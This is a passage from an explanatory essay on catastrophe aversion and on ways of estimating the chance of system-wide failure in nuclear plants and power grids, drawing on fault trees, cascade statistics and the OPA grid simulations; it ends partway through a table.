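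The further harm that follows large numbers of deaths is also a poor reason for weighting N deaths as N^a. With a = 1.2, the weight per death rises by 58% for every tenfold increase in size, whether from 1 to 10 deaths or from 20 million to 200 million. But a country's hospitals and courts function as well after ten deaths as after one. The harm per death might stay nearly constant up to many thousands of deaths and then rise steeply, a pattern that no single exponent can describe.

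### Accidents as signals

Some of the further harm from an accident depends little on how many people die. The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island killed nobody at the time, and experts expected few if any later deaths from cancer. Under the N^a formula, its social cost would be close to zero for any value of a. Yet the accident led to stricter regulation, expensive changes at other reactors and stronger opposition to nuclear power.

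Slovic and colleagues explained the reaction by treating accidents as signals. People took Three Mile Island as a warning that reactors were more dangerous, and less well understood, than they had believed. A train crash with many deaths may change much less, because people think they already know how safe trains are. Slovic and colleagues concluded that no function of the number of deaths (N) alone is good enough to guide public decisions, and they wanted planners to work out the likely consequences of each kind of accident in detail.

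A strong reaction to a single catastrophe can be reasonable, because the event can be evidence that the risk is higher than we thought. Suppose we are 99% sure that a type of reactor has one serious accident per 100,000 years of operation, and 1% sure that it has one per 1,000 years. Then an accident happens in the first year. An accident is 100 times as likely under the higher rate, so the two rates are now about equally probable, and the expected accident rate is about 25 times what it was. We would learn almost nothing from one more car crash, because we already have records of millions of them.

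But people also react strongly to disasters when they already know the risks. *The day after the disaster* (Liang, Rakow and colleagues, 2022) combined seven experiments in which 841 students repeatedly chose a house in one of three simulated villages. One village was safe. In another, a disaster struck once in 100 rounds on average and hit 90% of the houses. In the third, disasters came ten times as often and hit 9%. A house in either risky village had a 0.9% chance of damage per round, and participants could see the risks on screen throughout. They were still more inclined to move away after a rare large disaster than after a frequent small one. Over the whole experiment, though, they chose the two risky villages about equally often.

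Such reactions can themselves cause deaths. Liang and colleagues cite Gerd Gigerenzer's research on the year after the attacks of 11 September 2001, when many Americans drove instead of flying. Substantially more of them died on the roads than would have died in the air. A full estimate of the harm from a catastrophe would include these dispersed deaths, even though they came from a misjudgement.

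### Whether concentration matters in itself

To test the concentration claim, we need cases that differ only in how the deaths are grouped. Linnerooth-Buyer describes three risks to a group of 1,000 people. Each person has a one-in-1,000 chance of dying under each risk, so the expected number of deaths is always one.

| Risk to 1,000 people | Chance that nobody dies | Average deaths if anyone dies | Standard deviation |
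|---|---|---|---|
| Each person separately has a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying | 37% | 1.6 | 1 |
| A 1 in 10 chance that everyone faces a separate 1 in 100 risk | 90% | 10 | 3.2 |
| A 1 in 1,000 chance that everyone dies | 99.9% | 1,000 | 32 |

The middle row could describe a medicine that is probably harmless but has a 10% chance of causing cancer in one out of every 100 patients. This risk is more catastrophic than the one in the top row, even though those patients would die at different times and places and perhaps nobody would notice a disaster.

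One of several arguments for preferring spread-out harm is based on treating society like a cautious person, who would rather lose €100 for certain than take a 1% chance of losing €10,000. Economic models of climate catastrophe often make this assumption. However, people are cautious about money because each further euro lost hurts more as they get poorer, whereas death is no worse for the hundredth victim than for the first. If the hundredth death does more damage to the survivors, that damage is an additional harm.

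Yeo's *Eliciting and Assessing our Moral Risk Preferences* gives two other arguments. We may have a duty to guard against the worst outcome, or we may need to be careful because we don't know how much risk the people affected would accept. The duty has to take account of probability and can't simply ban the worst possible outcome, because all 1,000 people could die under any of the three risks, although the chance in the top row is too small to matter. We therefore still have to decide how much extra weight to give a large death toll.

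Linnerooth-Buyer suggests that people may also object to a single chance event deciding the whole group's fate, and prefer risks in which each person "spins his own wheel of fortune". She finds that preference easier to defend morally than an aversion to large numbers, because it doesn't make a life worth more when others die too. But this is an argument about control, and a lone passenger in a taxi has little more control than one of 300 passengers in a plane.

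The main reply to the concentration claim is that every life has equal weight, so a government should spend its money where it expects to save the most lives. Any exponent above 1 will sometimes lead it to save fewer. Suppose it can afford either to prevent two separate deaths a year or to remove a 1% annual chance of an accident that kills 100. The accident causes one expected death a year, but with an exponent of 1.2 it scores 2.5, while the two separate deaths score 2. The government would prevent the accident, and one more person would die each year on average.

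Giving extra weight to large death tolls can even leave everyone worse off. Suppose a government can replace the one-in-1,000 chance that all 1,000 people die together with a separate risk of 1.5 in 1,000 for each person. With a = 1.2, the shared risk scores about 4.0 and the separate risks about 1.8, even if the separate deaths are added into one total before scoring. The government would therefore make the change, although it makes each person 50% more likely to die. Rheinberger and Treich note that welfare rules of this general kind violate the *Pareto principle*, under which a change that everyone affected would choose counts as an improvement.

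A defender could answer that people care about more than their own survival. Some might accept a slightly higher personal risk to keep their whole family or town from disappearing. That is a good reason, but an analyst can count the loss of a town directly, and doing so wouldn't justify extra weight for 1,000 strangers who happen to die in the same year. Once the calculation includes every further harm, the case for the concentration claim is weak.

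### Equal risks can make deaths more concentrated

Catastrophe aversion also conflicts with fairness. In 1980 the decision analyst Ralph Keeney proved that when people's risks are independent, making them more equal makes the number of deaths more variable. An experiment by Keller and Sarin, which Rheinberger and Treich describe, contains a good example. A disease threatens 100 islanders, and each has a 15% chance of dying without treatment. A health officer could give everyone a low dose of serum, which reduces each person's risk to 10%. Or the officer could give the 50 northerners a double dose, which reduces their risk to 5%, and leave the 50 southerners at 15%. Either way, we would expect ten deaths. The variances are

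equal doses: 100 × 0.10 × 0.90 = 9

northerners only: 50 × 0.05 × 0.95 + 50 × 0.15 × 0.85 = 8.75

So the fairer plan is slightly more catastrophic. The variance equals the expected number of deaths minus the sum of the squared probabilities. With the expected number fixed at ten, that sum is smallest, and the variance largest, when everyone has the same risk. To reduce the variance to zero, the officer would have to let ten chosen people die for certain and make the other 90 completely safe, which few people would call the best plan.

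In this example the conflict has a much smaller effect than correlation. Equal doses add 0.25 to the variance, while a correlation of 0.01 between pairs of islanders would add about 9. Keeney's proof omits correlation, which limits its use for real catastrophes. *Catastrophe Aversion and Risk Equity in an Interdependent World* extends the proof to risks that depend on each other and derives the conditions under which more equity and more correlation make a situation more catastrophic.

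A concern for equal outcomes can also favour concentrating harm in one event. In one case, a coin toss decides whether two people both live or both die. In a second case, exactly one of them dies, and the coin decides which. Each person has a 50% chance of dying in both cases. Someone who dislikes unequal outcomes has a reason to prefer the first case, even though both people could die. The economist Marc Fleurbaey has proposed a measure of social welfare that ranks the first case higher. The usual measures, including a simple sum of everyone's wellbeing, rank the two cases equally.

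### What people choose

Regulators who give extra weight to large accidents often do so on the public's behalf, but surveys provide little evidence that the public wants this. Of the 19 results Rheinberger and Treich tabulated, 13 showed a preference for the more catastrophic risk, three showed catastrophe aversion and three were mixed.

Slovic and colleagues asked several hundred students whether they would rather reduce the frequency of accidents that kill one person or of accidents that kill 300. More than 70% preferred to reduce the single-death accidents, even though, as Rheinberger and Treich point out, reducing the frequency of the large accidents would have cut expected deaths by 10%. In a 1995 study by Jones-Lee and Loomes, 222 people compared 25 to 30 deaths in a single London Underground accident with the same number in separate accidents. Only 20% thought the single accident would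 be worse, while 67% thought the separate ones would be. Only 23% wanted to spend a safety budget on preventing large accidents.

Rheinberger (2010), in *Experimental Evidence Against the Paradigm of Mortality Risk Aversion*, gave lay people and hazard experts choices involving 1 to 100 deaths, and neither group was averse to large accidents. In his experiment on road accidents, the estimated value of a was 0.84, so one crash with six deaths counts as about 4.5 separate deaths. Participants said they would hold the authorities responsible for repeated small accidents but regarded rare large ones as bad luck. This may also help explain the London answers, since twenty-five fatal accidents on one railway suggest that something is wrong with how it is run.

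In the first of the three exceptions, 22 senior French officials showed strong catastrophe aversion, but they were responsible for local safety and may have been thinking of their duties. The second concerned nuclear accidents, which people dread more than most hazards. In the third, 100 out of 118 people would rather sacrifice one unnamed person than expose 100 people to a 1% risk each, but when Keller and Sarin repeated the question, 42 of their 53 participants chose the shared risk.

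Rheinberger and Treich warn against reading too much into these surveys. All the choices were hypothetical, few people are used to thinking like a government, and the questions usually left out what each option would cost. Most of the choices involved fewer than 1,000 deaths, so they reveal little about how people would judge events that could break a society.

People's choices also depend heavily on how the question is worded. In a well-known problem, a disease will kill 600 people unless the government acts. One programme is certain to save 200 of them, and the other has a one-in-three chance of saving all 600 and otherwise saves none. When the political scientist James Druckman described the outcomes as lives saved, 68% of participants chose the certain programme. When he described the same outcomes as deaths, 23% did, and when he mentioned both, 43% did.

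Some of the 13 results may not be about catastrophes. In the islander experiment, 52 of 53 participants chose equal doses, which counts as accepting a more catastrophic risk, but nobody would notice the difference between variances of 9 and 8.75. Keller and Sarin also asked which option was fairer, and the answers matched the choices almost perfectly, so participants may have been choosing what seemed fair. People may also find it hard to feel the difference between 100 deaths and 1,000, which psychologists call *psychophysical numbing*. If that explains their answers, the surveys are weak evidence of what a government ought to do.

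Later studies are more divided. Yeo asked people what was morally required instead of what they preferred. In one case, a ship's captain can save 45 of 50 stranded people for certain or take a 90% chance of saving all 50. Participants could answer that the captain must choose the certain rescue, must take the chance, or may do either. The certain rescue was the least popular answer, but the differences between the three were small enough that they could be due to chance. About half of the 400 participants failed an attention check, leaving 201 usable answers across this case and a similar one about toxic gas.

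The best evidence for the concentration claim comes from Spain. Abásolo and Tsuchiya (2019), in *Comparing aversions to outcome inequality and social risk in health and income*, interviewed 422 members of the public about an imaginary community of 1,000 people, all of whom would be seriously ill for two weeks and then recover. Respondents compared this with two alternatives. In one, a random 500 people would be ill for longer and the rest would stay well. In the other, there was a 50% chance that all 1,000 would be ill for longer and a 50% chance that nobody would be ill. Respondents were more averse to the second alternative, and since each person's risk is the same in both, the difference must come from how the illness is distributed.

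The illnesses would occur in different weeks, so overcrowded hospitals can't explain the respondents' answer. But when the loss was income instead of health, the same respondents were more averse to the alternative in which only half the community suffered. None of the scenarios involved deaths.

Abásolo and Tsuchiya suspect that their result for health differs from earlier ones partly because their respondents never compared the two alternatives directly. In a direct comparison, the unfairness of harming only half the group may stand out more. Attema, L'Haridon and van de Kuilen (2023) asked for a direct comparison in *An experimental investigation of social risk preferences for health*. Their 146 students and recent graduates considered two groups of people who might each lose several years of life. They could choose a loss to exactly one group, or a 50% chance that both groups would suffer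 the loss and a 50% chance that neither would. About 53% of choices favored a loss to exactly one group, a split that could easily be due to chance. Participants agreed far more about fairness, and 82% of choices gave both groups the same prospects beforehand.

The even split came mostly from people with opposite views, since many participants made the same choice in all three versions of the question. If a government gave extra weight to concentrated losses on behalf of a public divided this way, it would overrule about half of the people it represents.

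## Can the chance of a system-wide failure be estimated?

People who agree about how bad a catastrophe would be still need to know how likely it is. This is hard to estimate because many systems that could fail as a whole have never done so. Analysts can estimate the probability from the number of years without a system-wide failure, calculate it from the failure rates of the parts, or extrapolate from smaller failures. They can also study chosen scenarios without assigning them probabilities.

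### What quiet years can rule out

If a system has the same probability p of failing each year, independently of other years, the chance of n years without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. This falls below 5% once p is above about 3/n, so n failure-free years put the annual probability below about 3/n with 95% confidence. Fifty failure-free years rule out only probabilities above 6%, which for system B leaves any expected loss from zero to about 600 units a year. It would take 300 failure-free years to show that the probability is below 1%, and 30,000 to show that it is below 1 in 10,000.

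The estimate is still imprecise after a single failure. If a system has collapsed once in 50 years, its annual probability of collapse could be anywhere from about 0.05% to 11%, at the same level of confidence.

Pooling similar systems gives more years to count. *Analysis of precursor accidents in nuclear power* (Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues, 2018) reviewed the record of the world's nuclear power reactors, which by then had run for about 15,000 reactor-years. Five reactors had suffered core damage, in which the fuel partly melts: one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl and three at Fukushima. That is one per 3,000 reactor-years, with a 95% confidence interval from one per 10,000 to one per 1,000.

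However, a single tsunami caused all three failures at Fukushima, so the five failures weren't independent. If the true rate were one per 10,000 reactor-years, there would be a 2% chance of five or more independent failures but a 19% chance of three or more. Whether the record contradicts that rate therefore depends on whether we count damaged reactors or separate accidents. Pooling also assumes that the systems are alike and that their risk stays the same. There are also far fewer national power grids than reactors to pool.

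### Fault trees and event trees

In 1957 a study for the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) estimated that a severe reactor accident could kill 3,400 people, but nobody could calculate how likely one was. *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* (Wellock, 2021) describes two attempts to calculate this likelihood in the mid-1960s. One gave a major accident every 500 years of reactor operation, and the other gave probabilities as low as one in 10 quadrillion. The AEC's staff considered both useless.

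A better method, the *fault tree*, came from the US missile programme. It works backwards from a failure to the combinations of smaller faults that could cause it. In an early example, the tank of a household water heater bursts if the relief valve fails *and* the burner doesn't switch off, which happens if the temperature sensor, the controller *or* the gas valve fails. Analysts multiply the probabilities of independent faults that must occur together and add those of alternative faults. Adding is accurate enough when the probabilities are small.

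Suppose each of the four parts has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being broken when needed. The chance of a burst tank is then 0.001 × (0.001 + 0.001 + 0.001), or 3 in a million. But suppose limescale causes a tenth of the relief valve's failures and always jams the gas valve at the same time. This shared cause adds 0.001 × 0.1, or 100 in a million, so the true chance is more than 30 times the calculated one.

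A dispute that began in 1969 shows how large such differences can be. General Electric put the chance that a reactor's emergency shutdown system would fail when needed at less than one in 400 trillion. If five safeguards each failed once in 1,000 attempts, independently of one another, the chance of all five failing together would be similarly small. E. P. Epler, a consultant to the AEC's safety advisers, estimated about one in 1,000, because an electrical fire or a manufacturing defect could disable all the backups together. A manufacturing defect had already disabled the shutdown relays at a West German reactor.

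### The Reactor Safety Study

In 1972 the AEC recruited Norman Rasmussen, a professor of nuclear engineering, to lead a full calculation. Nearly 60 experts worked on the *Reactor Safety Study* of 1975, also known as WASH-1400. According to Wellock, its main innovation was to combine fault trees with *event trees*. An event tree works forwards from an initial fault, such as a broken cooling pipe, and branches at each safety system according to whether it works. Fault trees supply the probability of each branch. The analyst multiplies the probabilities along each path, adds up the paths that end in a melted core, and estimates how much harm each would cause.

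Before the team had built many fault trees, Rasmussen gave the commission a rough figure of one in a million for a core melt with serious health effects. The 1974 draft estimated the overall chance of an accident at one in 17,000 per reactor-year, which surprised even him. Most of the risk came from small leaks, human error and common-cause failures, while regulators had concentrated on more dramatic breakdowns.

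Critics attacked the study's incomplete data, faulty calculations and limited peer review. They also objected to a summary that compared the study's very uncertain figures with well-measured risks such as air crashes. In 1979 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which had taken over as regulator, partly rejected the study. During the accident at Three Mile Island later that year, operators misread a small leak of the kind the study had identified as a major danger. The study's reputation then recovered, and its method became standard.

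The overall estimate has also proved fairly accurate. Three accidents happened in 15,000 reactor-years. We would expect 0.9 if the chance were one in 17,000 per reactor-year, and 0.015 if it were one in a million. The comparison is rough because the study covered American plants and Chernobyl had a very different design.

Modern versions are very large. The model for the Leibstadt plant in Switzerland has 4,260 fault trees, 21,730 basic events and 350 groups of components that could fail from a common cause. Yet nobody can prove that such a model includes every way an accident could happen. Wheatley and colleagues cite a finding that the NRC's models had missed 30% of the significant near misses at US plants between 2000 and 2010.

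### Nuclear losses and the instability of safety estimates

*Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems* (Sornette, Maillart and Kröger, 2012) compared loss curves from 1970s safety analysis with 99 nuclear events that had killed someone or caused more than $50,000 in damage. The recorded losses followed a power law with a tail exponent of 0.7 ± 0.1. Events costing over $1 billion were about 100 times as frequent as the safety analysis implied.

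They suggest that the analysis underestimated cascades. In their model, an accident moves on to the next level of severity with probability β, and each level adds Λ times as much damage as the one before. If Λ is above 1, the tail exponent is

|ln β| / ln Λ

The first and last rows below use the values they fitted, and the middle row changes only β.

| Case | β | Λ | Tail exponent | How many times rarer a loss becomes when it is 100 times as large |
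|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety analysis | 0.90 | 1.05 | 2.2 | about 20,000 |
| Safety analysis with a higher β | 0.95 | 1.05 | 1.05 | about 130 |
| Recorded losses | 0.95 | 1.10 | 0.54 | about 12 |

Raising both values by about 5% turns a risk with a finite mean and variance into one with neither. Sornette and colleagues therefore call the classification of safety "intrinsically unstable" when failures can cascade. Their model fits only roughly, giving an exponent of 0.54 for the recorded losses, compared with the 0.7 they measured directly.

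The hundredfold gap is less certain than the instability. The records came largely from news reports, and Sornette and colleagues warn that the data aren't reliable enough to guide policy. The records also cover many kinds of nuclear facility and include lost production, while the safety analysis concerned power reactors, so these differences may explain part of the gap.

Specialists in safety analysis reply that the method is sound but that many studies deliberately leave out external hazards such as floods. This omission explains some of the gap, but it doesn't help anyone who needs the total risk. Ayoub and Sornette (2022) attribute 95% of the risk to external factors in *Comprehensive empirical assessment of nuclear power*.

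### Dragon kings

Some researchers think even a power law underestimates the largest events. *Dragon-Kings, Black Swans and the Prediction of Crises* (2009) calls events "dragon kings" if they are much larger than the power law for smaller ones would predict. They might occur when an accident passes a point beyond which nobody can control it.

*Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette, 2015) looked for such outliers in a larger set of 174 nuclear events. Fukushima alone accounted for nearly 60% of the total damage. When events were measured by the radiation released, the four largest (Chernobyl, Fukushima, Three Mile Island and the 1957 Kyshtym explosion in the Soviet Union) formed a cluster well above the fitted line. A model that treated this cluster separately fitted better, with a p-value of 0.04, meaning that chance alone would produce an improvement this large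 about 4% of the time.

That evidence is weak because the test used only 15 events. For financial losses, the p-values were around 0.1, and the largest losses still seemed to lie on a straight line. Three Mile Island also fits poorly in a group of runaway disasters because it harmed hardly anyone.

*Black swans or dragon kings?* (Janczura and Weron, 2011) showed that whether an event is an outlier can depend on which curve is fitted to the data. The paper examined insured losses from US catastrophes between 1990 and 2004. Under a curve fitted to all the losses, two of the three largest looked like outliers. Under a power law fitted only to the upper tail, all three, including Hurricane Andrew and the attack on the World Trade Center, were within the expected range.

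Sornette and Ouillon (2012) defend the idea, but in *Dragon-kings* they call the field "very delicate and difficult", partly because data are scarce. Pazsit and Avdic (2026), in *Search for Scaling Laws in Nuclear and Radiological Events*, concluded only that the severity of nuclear events "may follow a power law".

This uncertainty makes the expected loss uncertain too. Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette estimated that nuclear accidents cost an average of $1.5 billion a year if Fukushima is the worst possible case, and $5.5 billion if the worst case is ten times as costly. They also estimated a 50% chance of another loss on Fukushima's scale within 50 years, but warned of "tremendous estimation uncertainty".

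### Learning from ordinary outages

The small number of disasters would matter much less if large cascades were just small ones that kept spreading. Analysts could then estimate the propagation rate from ordinary outages, of which a large utility records hundreds every year, and use a branching process to calculate the probability of a large cascade.

Dobson and Carreras (2010), in *Number and propagation of line outages in cascading events*, tried this with a North American utility's ten-year record of 8,864 transmission line outages. They assumed that a gap of more than an hour between outages starts a new cascade, and that a gap of more than a minute starts a new stage of the same cascade. These rules grouped the outages into 5,227 cascades. The first stages contained 6,254 outages and the second stages 1,143, so each first-stage outage led to an average of 0.18 second-stage outages (1,143/6,254).

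The rate rose to 0.38 at the next step, then 0.52 and 0.68, before levelling off at about 0.75. The longer a cascade had already lasted, the more each outage tended to cause others. A single average over all stages would be 0.29, which understates the danger once a cascade is under way. A branching process with the rising rates closely matched the recorded numbers of outages per cascade. But the rates came from the same data, so this didn't test its forecasts.

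Dobson (2018), in *Finding a Zipf distribution and cascading propagation metric*, found a simpler pattern in 14 years of records. The probability that a cascade has exactly k stages was roughly proportional to 1/k³. By this rule, 0.5% of cascades reach ten or more stages. During storms, the probability falls more slowly with k, and 3.7% of cascades reach ten or more stages.

Dobson calculated that 1,000 cascades are enough to estimate the 0.5% figure to within a factor of 1.5, with 95% confidence. The utility had 6,687 cascades in 14 years, or about 478 a year, so collecting 1,000 would take about two years, which is far quicker than waiting for collapses. Dobson gave 1.3 years, but he based this on 782 cascades a year, which is actually the utility's yearly number of outages.

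Actual records also have an advantage over simulations because they reflect every mechanism that operated, while simulations include only some of the dozens that are plausible, as Dobson, Carreras and colleagues (2015) point out in *Obtaining Statistics of Cascading Line Outages Spreading in an Electric Transmission Network*. In their data, failures moved beyond the neighbouring lines at 60% of the steps, and half of all steps covered more than 100 miles of the network.

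### Where this method fails

A cascade of ten stages is usually far from a system-wide failure, and the two models give very different estimates for much longer cascades. The longest cascade in the ten-year record had 110 stages. If the propagation rate stays at 0.75, the chance of even one such cascade in ten years is less than one in a billion. Under the 1/k³ rule, it is about 15%. Both models describe short cascades well, so data on short cascades alone can't show which model better estimates the chance of a system-wide failure.

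The long cascade may not have been a chain of cause and effect. The method groups outages only by time, so a storm that brings down lines one after another for hours would look the same. This matters because stronger protection against spreading failures would do little to prevent storm damage.

Other simplifications could make the estimate too low or out of date. *Estimating the Propagation of Interdependent Cascading Outages with Multi-Type Branching Processes* (2014) finds that counting only one type of outage underestimates propagation. *A Markovian influence graph formed from utility line outage data* (2019) treats the grid as unchanged over the 14 years of records it uses.

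The number of outages is also a poor guide to the loss. For one local utility, *Measuring outage resilience in a distribution system with the number of outages* reports a tail exponent of 1.3 for outages per event and 0.83 for the minutes customers spent without power. The loss has a much heavier tail, so the probability of a large loss can't simply be read from the probability of many outages.

The method is least useful for new kinds of failure, such as the high-voltage cascade behind the Iberian blackout. An attacker could choose the most damaging lines, disable their protection and strike again during repairs. An analyst can start the model with any number of initial outages, but the model would still use the propagation rate from accidents.

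Nuclear analysts learn from near misses in a similar way. They estimate the probability that each one would have gone on to damage the core, add up these probabilities, and divide by the number of reactor-years. Ten near misses with a probability of 1% each count as a tenth of an accident. Using this method, Wheatley and colleagues found that the US rate fell about a hundredfold after Three Mile Island, to below one in 10,000 reactor-years. Rose and Sweeting, who counted actual core melts worldwide, estimated one in 3,704 reactor-years and found little or no sign of learning. Near misses provide far more data, but their probabilities come from the same kind of model that they are supposed to check.

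### Extreme value theory

Statisticians have a general method for extrapolating from large losses to even larger ones. *Extreme value theory* shows that, under broad conditions, the amounts by which losses exceed a high threshold follow approximately the same family of curves, whatever the distribution of ordinary losses. Among losses above the threshold, the share that exceed it by more than y is

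(1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ)

Here σ sets the scale and ξ the shape. If ξ is positive, the tail is heavy and its exponent is 1/ξ. If ξ is zero, the formula becomes an exponential. If ξ is negative, there is a largest possible loss. Analysts fit the curve to past losses and use it to estimate the chance of a loss larger than any on record.

The result is very sensitive to ξ. Suppose 100 losses above the threshold give an estimate of ξ = 1. Its standard error is (1 + ξ)/√100 = 0.2, so values from 0.6 to 1.4 are plausible. With σ fixed, the share of losses that exceed the threshold by more than 100σ is about 1 in 100 at ξ = 1, but it could be anywhere from 1 in 950 to 1 in 34.

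Choosing the threshold is difficult too. A high threshold leaves few losses to fit, while a low one includes ordinary losses that may follow a different curve. Janczura and Weron fitted power laws to simulated samples of 1,000 values from a stretched exponential. Fits to roughly the top 10% of values passed a 95% test in 94% of samples, even though the values did not come from a power law. Fits to roughly the top 25% passed in 22% of samples.

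More data won't help if the largest failures have a different cause than smaller ones. In the version of system A with a rare fault that hits every element, losses stay near 100 until the fault occurs. An analyst would fit a thin tail to these records and conclude that a loss of 10,000 is practically impossible, although its annual chance is 1 in 10,000. System B has no smaller losses to fit.

### Stress tests

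A *stress test* checks whether a system would survive a severe scenario. It can expose a weakness that has never caused a loss. Someone who asked what would happen if system B's shared part failed would discover the danger at once, without knowing how likely the failure was. Stress tests can also cover deliberate attacks, which past accident rates can't predict.

The results depend on which scenarios people choose. Pescaroli and colleagues note that planners commonly prepare for a "reasonable worst case", which leaves out very unlikely variations. At Vesuvius, for example, Italian planners prepare for an eruption like that of 1631 rather than a larger one like that of AD 79, which they give a probability of 1%. This limit keeps preparations affordable, but it can exclude the events that contribute most to the expected loss.

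Analysts also can't use a stress test to determine how much a protection is worth. The AEC's 1957 study was in effect a stress test, and without a probability, its death toll could support either shutting every reactor or doing nothing. Analysts can still compare two protections that cost the same if one of them helps in every scenario.

### A track record that would justify trust

Nobody can confirm a tiny probability of failure just by watching for failures. In the debate over emergency shutdown, AEC staff suggested a limit of one in ten million per year for any single type of accident. Confirming that reactors met this limit would take 30 million reactor-years without such an accident, or 75,000 years with 400 reactors.

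Analysts can first test their method on simulated data, where they know the right answer. Lin, Moussawi and colleagues (2017), in *Limits of Risk Predictability in a Cascading Alternating Renewal Process Model*, simulated fires in artificial cities and then tried to recover the probabilities they had put in. Making the record four times as long halved the typical error. The largest errors came from separating fires that started in a house from those that spread to it, which is similar to telling storms from cascades. But this kind of test assumes that the model is right, so a method could pass it and still fail in practice.

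A more convincing test would be to publish forecasts for many separate systems in advance. If analysts gave 1,000 unconnected local networks a 1% chance each of a complete failure in the coming year, we would expect about ten failures, and almost certainly between 4 and 17. Thirty failures would show that the estimates were too low. Analysts could test Dobson's method in a similar way at other utilities. Using two years of records from a utility like the one he studied, they should predict about 24 cascades of ten or more stages in the following decade, give or take five.

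For fault trees, regulators could track the share of near misses that followed a path missing from the model. That share was 30% in the US study. It should fall over time and also be low at plants whose records the modellers hadn't seen.

Methods that work for medium-sized failures may still give wrong estimates for a total collapse. Researchers could partly check this by applying the methods to records from before known collapses, such as those in Italy in 2003 and Iberia in 2025, and to records from grids that didn't collapse. If the methods gave clearly higher probabilities for the grids that later collapsed, using no information about the outcome, there would be good reason to use their estimates to calculate expected loss.

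## Does preventing small failures make large ones more likely?

Preventing small failures might also prevent some large ones, because every large cascade begins as a small one. But it could also make large failures more likely in three ways. People may use up an added safety margin by loading the system more heavily. Weaknesses that small failures would have exposed may build up unnoticed. And links that help elements share small shocks can carry large ones to all of them. If any of these effects is strong, we cannot manage dispersed losses and system-wide failures separately.

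### How a grid uses up its safety margin

Suppose a power line carries 80% of its limit, and engineers raise the limit by 25%. The line then carries 64% of its limit, but if demand grows by 1.8% a year, it will be back at 80% in about 12 years. Power companies may use up the margin much sooner. Ren, Dobson and Carreras (2008), in *Long-Term Effect of the n-1 Criterion on Cascading Line Outages*, cite earlier work on equipment that companies installed for reliability but soon used to trade more power. They compare this to widening a road, which relieves congestion only until more drivers start using it.

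The OPA simulation follows this process over many years. Its name comes from the institutions that developed it: Oak Ridge National Laboratory, the Power Systems Engineering Research Center and the University of Alaska. Each simulated day has five steps:

1. Demand rises by 0.005%, or about 1.8% a year, and also fluctuates at random.
2. Each line has a small chance of failing.
3. The program recalculates the power flows and adjusts the generators, cutting off customers only as a last resort.
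4. Each overloaded line fails with a fixed probability. If any line fails, the program returns to step 3.
5. When no more lines fail, the program records how much power customers lost. If they lost any, it raises the limits of the lines that failed, typically by 7%.

The program also adds generators when spare generating capacity falls below about 20%.

In this model, lines become stronger only after a blackout, so a measure that prevents small blackouts also prevents the upgrades that would have followed them. Newman, Carreras, Lynch and Dobson tested several measures with OPA in *Exploring Complex Systems Aspects of Blackout Risk and Mitigation* (2011). In some cases, suppressing small blackouts made large ones more frequent. In others, blackouts of all sizes became rarer, but the ratio of large to small ones stayed about the same.

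OPA can reproduce past blackouts reasonably well. In *Validating the OPA cascading blackout model on a 19402 bus transmission network*, Carreras, Reynolds-Barredo and colleagues compared the model with records from western North America. With suitable settings, versions with 1,553 and 2,504 nodes matched the sizes of blackouts and the number of lines that failed in each. A version with 19,402 nodes fitted badly until the team made overloaded lines on the grid's outer branches ten times less likely to fail. However, the team chose some settings to fit the records, and matching past blackouts doesn't show that the model can predict what a new safety measure would do. OPA also leaves out voltage problems, so it couldn't have produced the cascade that blacked out Spain and Portugal.

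### Surviving the loss of any one component

The main safety rule for power grids is the *N-1 criterion*, which requires a grid to withstand the failure of any single component, such as a line or a generator. Capitanescu describes it as a compromise between cost and security, because protecting a grid against every possible combination of failures would be unaffordable and perhaps impossible.

Ren and colleagues used OPA to study the rule's long-term effects on a 118-node test grid. Under one policy, engineers strengthened lines only after they had failed in a blackout. Under the other, they regularly checked what would happen if each of the ten most critical lines failed, and strengthened any other line that would then overload. The simulation produced 50,000 cascades, many of which cut off no customers, and the team analysed the last 30,000, after the grid had settled into a steady pattern.

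The N-1 rule led to fewer small blackouts than repairing lines after the event, but large blackouts were about equally frequent under both policies. Checking only one critical line instead of ten led to many more small blackouts, while checking 50 instead of ten made almost no difference.

These results show how preventing small blackouts could seem to cause large ones, but they don't show that it does. If a grid has 90 small blackouts and 10 large ones, and a new rule prevents 50 of the small ones, the share of blackouts that are large rises from 10% to 20%, even though large blackouts are no more frequent than before.

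However, the N-1 rule required about four times as much line capacity per megawatt delivered as the repair policy. Some lines carried only 10% of their limit while others carried 95%. Even if a blackout's cost rises only in proportion to the power lost, larger blackouts carried more than twice the risk of smaller ones under the N-1 rule. The extra capacity therefore mainly reduced smaller blackouts, which contributed less to the total risk.

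The N-1 rule may have avoided the side effect in the 2011 study because it strengthens lines before they fail. A measure's effect on large failures may therefore depend largely on whether it removes a weakness or only stops that weakness from causing a small failure.

### When stress builds up

Firefighters who put out every small forest fire may leave behind dead wood that feeds a larger one. Suppose a forest gains 10 units of fuel a year. Small fires burn an average of 8 units a year, and a large fire burns 100 units every 50 years, an average of 2 a year. If firefighters prevent half of the small fires, large fires must eventually burn an average of 6 units a year. A 100-unit fire would then happen about every 17 years instead of every 50.

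This argument holds only if nothing else removes the fuel. If crews cleared 4 units of dead wood a year, large fires would be no more frequent than before. A mechanic who replaces a cracked aircraft part also removes the danger before it causes a failure. A power grid can work either way, because engineers can strengthen a weak line or keep it running until several weak lines fail together.

Preventing small failures also leaves less data for estimating the risk of large ones. If the utility that Dobson studied prevented nine out of ten cascades, it would need about 20 years of records instead of two to estimate the risk of long cascades, and the estimate could be out of date by the time it was ready.

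### Is there a best size for a power grid?

A larger grid can bring in power from further away when a local plant fails, but it also gives a cascade more lines to spread through. Carreras, Newman and Dobson (2014), in *Does size matter?*, studied this trade-off by using OPA to compare single grids of up to 1,600 nodes with sets of separate 100-node grids with the same total number of nodes.

The separate grids had more blackouts because they couldn't draw power from each other when demand was unusually high. The average blackout was about the same size in both cases, but the largest ones were much larger in the 1,600-node grid. Its blackout sizes had a power-law tail, while those in the separate grids had an exponential tail.

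The team assumed that a blackout's duration is proportional to its size, so a blackout twice as large costs four times as much. When an overloaded line had a 3.7% chance of failing at each step, one grid of 1,000 nodes carried about the same risk as ten grids of 100. The single grid carried less risk than the separate grids at lower probabilities of line failure and more at higher ones.

The best size was the one at which a single grid had the greatest advantage over separate grids. This size depended strongly on how well lines coped with overloads.

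| Chance that an overloaded line fails | Best size of grid | Size at which separate grids become better |
|---|---|---|
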